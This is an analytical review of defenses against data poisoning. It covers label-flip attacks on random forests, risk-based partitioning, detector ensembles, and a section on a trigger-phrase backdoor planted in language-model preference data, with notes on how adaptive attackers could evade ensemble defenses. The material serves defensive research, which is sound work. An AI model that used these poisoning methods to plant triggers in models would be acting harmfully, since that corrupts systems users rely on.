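Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, measured the damage on four two-class tasks. The training sets contained 11,607 records of Android apps, 2,901 emails, 1,628 descriptions of musk and non-musk molecules, and 864 descriptions of eye images with or without signs of diabetic disease. The attacker flipped the labels of a randomly chosen 10 to 35% of the examples and knew nothing about the classifier or the defense.

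The defense was a partitioned ensemble of 3 to 21 random forests, each trained on an equal share of the data. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Data and defense | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, one forest | 98.8% | 96.5% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| Android apps, 21 forests | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Email, one forest | 94.9% | 91.7% | 88.8% | 77.5% |
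| Email, 21 forests | 90.1% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| Molecules, one forest | 91.9% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 69.5% |
| Molecules, 21 forests | 88.2% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 81.4% |
| Eye images, one forest | 69.9% | 68.1% | 63.9% | 52.3% |
| Eye images, 21 forests | 67.6% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 58.3% |

No proof can guarantee a vote of 21 members against more than 10 flipped labels, but the ensembles withstood far more than that. In the largest test, the attacker flipped more than 4,000.

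Splitting the data could also reduce accuracy. Anisetti and colleagues mainly compared each classifier's accuracy under attack with its own accuracy on clean data, which makes large ensembles look better than they are. On email data, 21 forests were 4.8 percentage points less accurate than one forest when neither was poisoned, and they were still less accurate when 10% of the labels were wrong. Three forests were a better choice at that level, with 93.1% accuracy, but they fell to 83.8% when 35% of the labels were wrong.

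Splitting the training data leaves the poisoned share of each member's data about the same, as bagging does. With 35% of the Android labels flipped, each of 21 forests trains on about 553 apps, about 193 of them mislabeled. This conflicts with Anisetti and colleagues' suggestion that splitting helps because each member trains on a smaller fraction of poisoned data.

A more likely explanation is that random flips mislead different forests about different apps, so the vote corrects many of their mistakes. In a single forest, each flipped example is in about 63% of the trees, so those trees can all make the same mistake. If this explanation is right, growing every tree on a small random sample of the whole training set might work about as well as splitting the data, though the study did not test this. The vote would also help much less if the attacker flipped the labels of one particular kind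 of spam, because every forest would then learn the same wrong rule.

The attacker also changed feature values by setting them to zero, replacing them with values typical of the other class, or moving them outside their valid range. These changes lowered the accuracy of a single forest by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Setting values to zero often had no effect because many were already zero, including 92% of those in the Android data. Splitting the data mostly just reduced accuracy because there was so little damage to prevent.

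To make the parts equal in size, the defense hashed the examples and then dealt them out to the forests in turn. One added example could therefore move others to different forests, so the usual proof for partitioned ensembles wouldn't cover added examples. It would still cover flipped labels, because the hash ignored the label.

Other tests found single forests harder to damage. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that flipping 5 to 20% of the labels lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while two linear classifiers lost more. The number of classes may explain why results differ between tests. If an attacker scatters wrong labels over nine other classes, each class gets only a few, whereas with two classes every flip supports the same wrong answer. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023),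 in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, also found random forests relatively robust and attributed this to their being ensembles. The attacker in that study did not adapt the poison to the classifier.

Random flips understate what a well-informed attacker can do. Demontis and colleagues had no suitable method for designing poison against forests, but Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) developed one in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*. Their attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings, and repeatedly looks for the label whose flip would lower accuracy most. Trying every label before each flip means growing up to 2.5 million trees for 500 flips among 5,000 examples.

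Timber saves time by working out which part of a tree a label flip could change and regrowing only that part. Calzavara and colleagues extended the attack from single trees to random forests, so here the attacker did know that the target was an ensemble. Timber was more effective than earlier attacks, faster, or both. Two existing defenses reduced the damage but did not stop the attack.

### Choosing which member gets the risky examples

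Hashing and random assignment tend to spread poison evenly. Researchers at the University of Milan tried to improve on these methods by estimating which examples an attacker is most likely to poison.

*Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data* (Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani, 2023) assumes that attackers prefer examples near the boundary between the classes. To find these examples, the paper's method trains a linear SVM and gives the highest risk score to the examples that determine its boundary. It then removes those examples, trains the SVM again and gives the next group a slightly lower score. After ten rounds, the remaining examples get the lowest score.

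Next, they divide the data so that similar examples go to different members, a procedure called anti-clustering. It maximizes the total distance between examples in the same part. To separate risky examples more strongly, they use the adjusted distance

$$d_{ij}=\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert}{\max(r_i,r_j)},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the risk values. Risky examples then count as closer together than they really are, so the procedure tries harder to keep them apart. If an attacker flips one label, the member that trains on it may make mistakes nearby, but the other members have correctly labeled neighbors and can outvote it.

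Mauri and colleagues tested this on 13,007 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, using an ensemble of 15 neural networks. The attacker relabeled 1s as 7s, starting with the risky ones. Of the images, 6,742 are 1s, and the second column of the table is derived from that count.

| Labels flipped | Share of 1s labeled 7 | One network | Random split | Risk-based split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
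| 10% | 19% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| 20% | 39% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| 25% | 48% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| 30% | 58% | 57.3% | 59.1% | 53.6% |

The risk-based split was clearly better at 10% and 20%. All three methods failed once most of the 1s were mislabeled, because a typical member's training data then contained more mislabeled 1s than correctly labeled ones.

Mauri and colleagues also divided 4,465 images of program behavior among five ensemble members and relabeled malware as harmless. With 20% of the labels flipped, 90% of the risk-based ensemble's test predictions were the same as without poisoning, compared with 82% for a random split and 77% for a single network. They call this measure certified accuracy, but it is an experimental result and does not guarantee the same result under other attacks. It also includes predictions that were wrong both before and after the attack.

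The simulated attacker knew the training data but not the learning algorithm. It chose its targets with the same SVM procedure the defender used to find risky examples, which gave the defender an advantage.

In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a defender should spread poisoned data across an ensemble's members. Suppose an attacker flips 299 of 2,719 labels and the ensemble has nine members. An even split gives each member about 33 wrong labels, or 11% of its data. If the defender could send all 299 wrong labels to one member, the other eight would have none and could outvote it.

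Bena and colleagues use three signs of possible poisoning:

1. The example's distance from the boundary of a linear SVM.
2. Its average distances from nearby examples of its own class and of the other class, using up to 50 neighbors.
3. Its distances from the centers of the two classes.

Each sign gives the example a 0 or a 1. The Count rule adds up the three results, so the risk score runs from 0 to 3. The Max rule gives a score of 1 if any sign is positive. The defender can then distribute the examples at each risk level evenly among the members (Round-robin), or send all those with the highest score to one member and distribute the rest (Sink).

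In the first test of the routing rules, the defender knew exactly which labels were wrong. The attacker flipped 2% to 11% of the labels, relabeling spam as legitimate mail or musk molecules as non-musk. The table gives the average recall, the share of spam or musk molecules that the classifier detects.

| Treatment of the flipped examples | Email | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| None, single classifier | 80.4% | 79.3% |
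| Delete them, single classifier | 87.4% | 84.1% |
| Send them all to one member | 84.5% | 72.2% |
| Spread them evenly | 81.6% | 72.2% |

On the email data, concentrating the poison worked better than spreading it by almost three percentage points, which supports the idea behind the method. On the molecule data, both ensembles did worse than an undefended classifier, even though the defender knew where all the poison was. Bena and colleagues attribute this to the small training set and to the poison's concentration in a few groups of similar molecules. Sending those examples to one member leaves the other members with little data about an entire group.

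They therefore tested the actual risk scores only on email. Averaged over both attacks and all ensemble sizes, Count with Sink raised recall by 2.0 percentage points over the single classifier. Splitting by hash raised it by 1.4 points, Count with Round-robin by 1.3 and Max with Round-robin by 1.1. Max with Sink lowered it by 46.8 points, probably because it sent so many examples to one member that the others had too little spam to learn from. Bena and colleagues did not test purely random assignment.

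The advantage over hashing is small, since 0.6 percentage points is fewer than three of the roughly 450 spam emails in the test set. The advantage grew with the amount of poison. When at least 6% of the labels were flipped, Count with Sink raised recall by 4.7 points. When 5% or less were flipped, the risk-based ensembles were on average slightly worse than the single classifier.

Even these gains may be hard to reproduce. The researchers set the cutoffs for the three signs after analyzing the data, and they used different cutoffs for each of the two attacks, but an operator would not know which attack to expect. One attack flipped the labels of the points closest to an SVM's boundary, and the other flipped the labels of those closest to the center of the opposite class, so the defender looked for much the same features that the attacker had used to choose the points. The attacker knew the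 training data but not the classifier or the defense.

An attacker who knew the defense could flip labels that get low risk scores. Sending suspicious examples to one member of a large ensemble is almost the same as deleting them, so this method has the same weakness as the filters that Koh and colleagues evaded. The risk scores also depend on the whole training set, so one poisoned example can change which members other examples are assigned to, and the usual guarantee for partitioned ensembles doesn't apply.

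### Language models trained on poisoned preferences

Developers often train language models on preference data, which consist of prompts with two answers each and a record of which one people preferred. Ghitu and Wicker gave guarantees for partitioned language models and also tested an attack on this kind of training.

The attacker altered about 10% of the data so that the prompt ended with "What do you think?" and the preferred answer mentioned a chosen subject. The attacker wanted the model to bring up the subject whenever a user added the same question. Ghitu and Wicker measured the attack's success by how much more often the model mentioned the subject after the question than a model trained on clean data did.

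One experiment compared a single model trained on all the data with a partitioned ensemble of 20 models. The table gives attack success for three small models at a temperature of 0.25, at which they usually output their most likely token.

| Subject | OLMo-1B, single | OLMo-1B, ensemble | Gemma2-2B, single | Gemma2-2B, ensemble | Qwen1.5-4B, single | Qwen1.5-4B, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
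| Immigration | 9.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 33.6% | 3.7% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 26.8% | 1.4% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| Tesla | 34.2% | 2.8% | 10.9% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 1.6% |

At a temperature of 0.8, which makes the choice of tokens more random, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model but at most 5.7% of the time on an ensemble.

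Splitting the data probably did not dilute the poison, although Ghitu and Wicker do not report how much each part contained. The attacker altered 10% of the whole data set, so about 10% of every member's data was poisoned unless the split happened to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. A vote of 20 members can be guaranteed against at most nine changed examples, so the guarantee cannot explain the result either.

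The amount of training did differ. To keep the total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each member for only 250. For OLMo-1B, each step used 80 examples, so the single model processed about 40,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats, and each member about 2,000. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, was also below its full value for a member's first 100 steps. Each member may simply have learned less overall, including less of the attacker's association.

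Voting itself may also have helped, apart from any dilution. Suppose each of the 20 members mentioned Trump 35.7% of the time, as the single OLMo-1B model did, and did so independently of the others. In a yes-or-no vote, a majority would mention him only about 6% of the time. Voting on tokens makes agreement even harder, because the members have to produce the same word at the same point in the answer.

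To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to measure attack success on individual members and on a single model trained for 250 steps, but they report neither. The attack was also a standard one, not designed for an ensemble. An attacker who expected a vote could start every poisoned answer with the same words, making it easier for the members to agree on them.

### Malware and intrusion detectors in 2026

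An ensemble is much better protected when the attacker can reach only one part of the data. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) simulates three organizations that share an intrusion detector but not their network traffic. Each organization trains a random forest of 100 trees on its own traffic, and a server pools all 300 trees and combines their votes. The traffic comes from CICIDS2017, a public collection of normal activity and attacks. One dishonest organization flips up to 60% of its own labels.

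| Labels flipped by one organization | Accuracy of its own forest | Accuracy of the pooled forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The 200 honest trees outvoted the 100 poisoned ones. The dishonest organization did not know how the server combined the forests, but this knowledge would not have given it more than a third of the votes. Two dishonest organizations would have had a majority. Muallem and colleagues ran the simulation only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. They point out that the server could catch a dishonest participant by checking each forest on the same clean test data, though the damage became obvious only when at least 40% of the labels were wrong.

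Poison aimed at particular files is much harder to outvote. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, tried to make eight kinds of malware detector misclassify 60 chosen programs, half harmful and half harmless. Their attacker knew nothing about the detectors or any defense. Poison amounting to 0.06% of the training data per target made the undefended detectors misclassify 92% of the targets on average. The detectors remained almost as accurate on other programs, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

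Yang and colleagues then tried six defenses, including a partitioned ensemble with five members. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time against the best of the six, so it succeeded at least that often against the partitioned ensemble. A vote of five members can be guaranteed against at most two added examples, and even 0.06% of a 10,000-file training set is six files.
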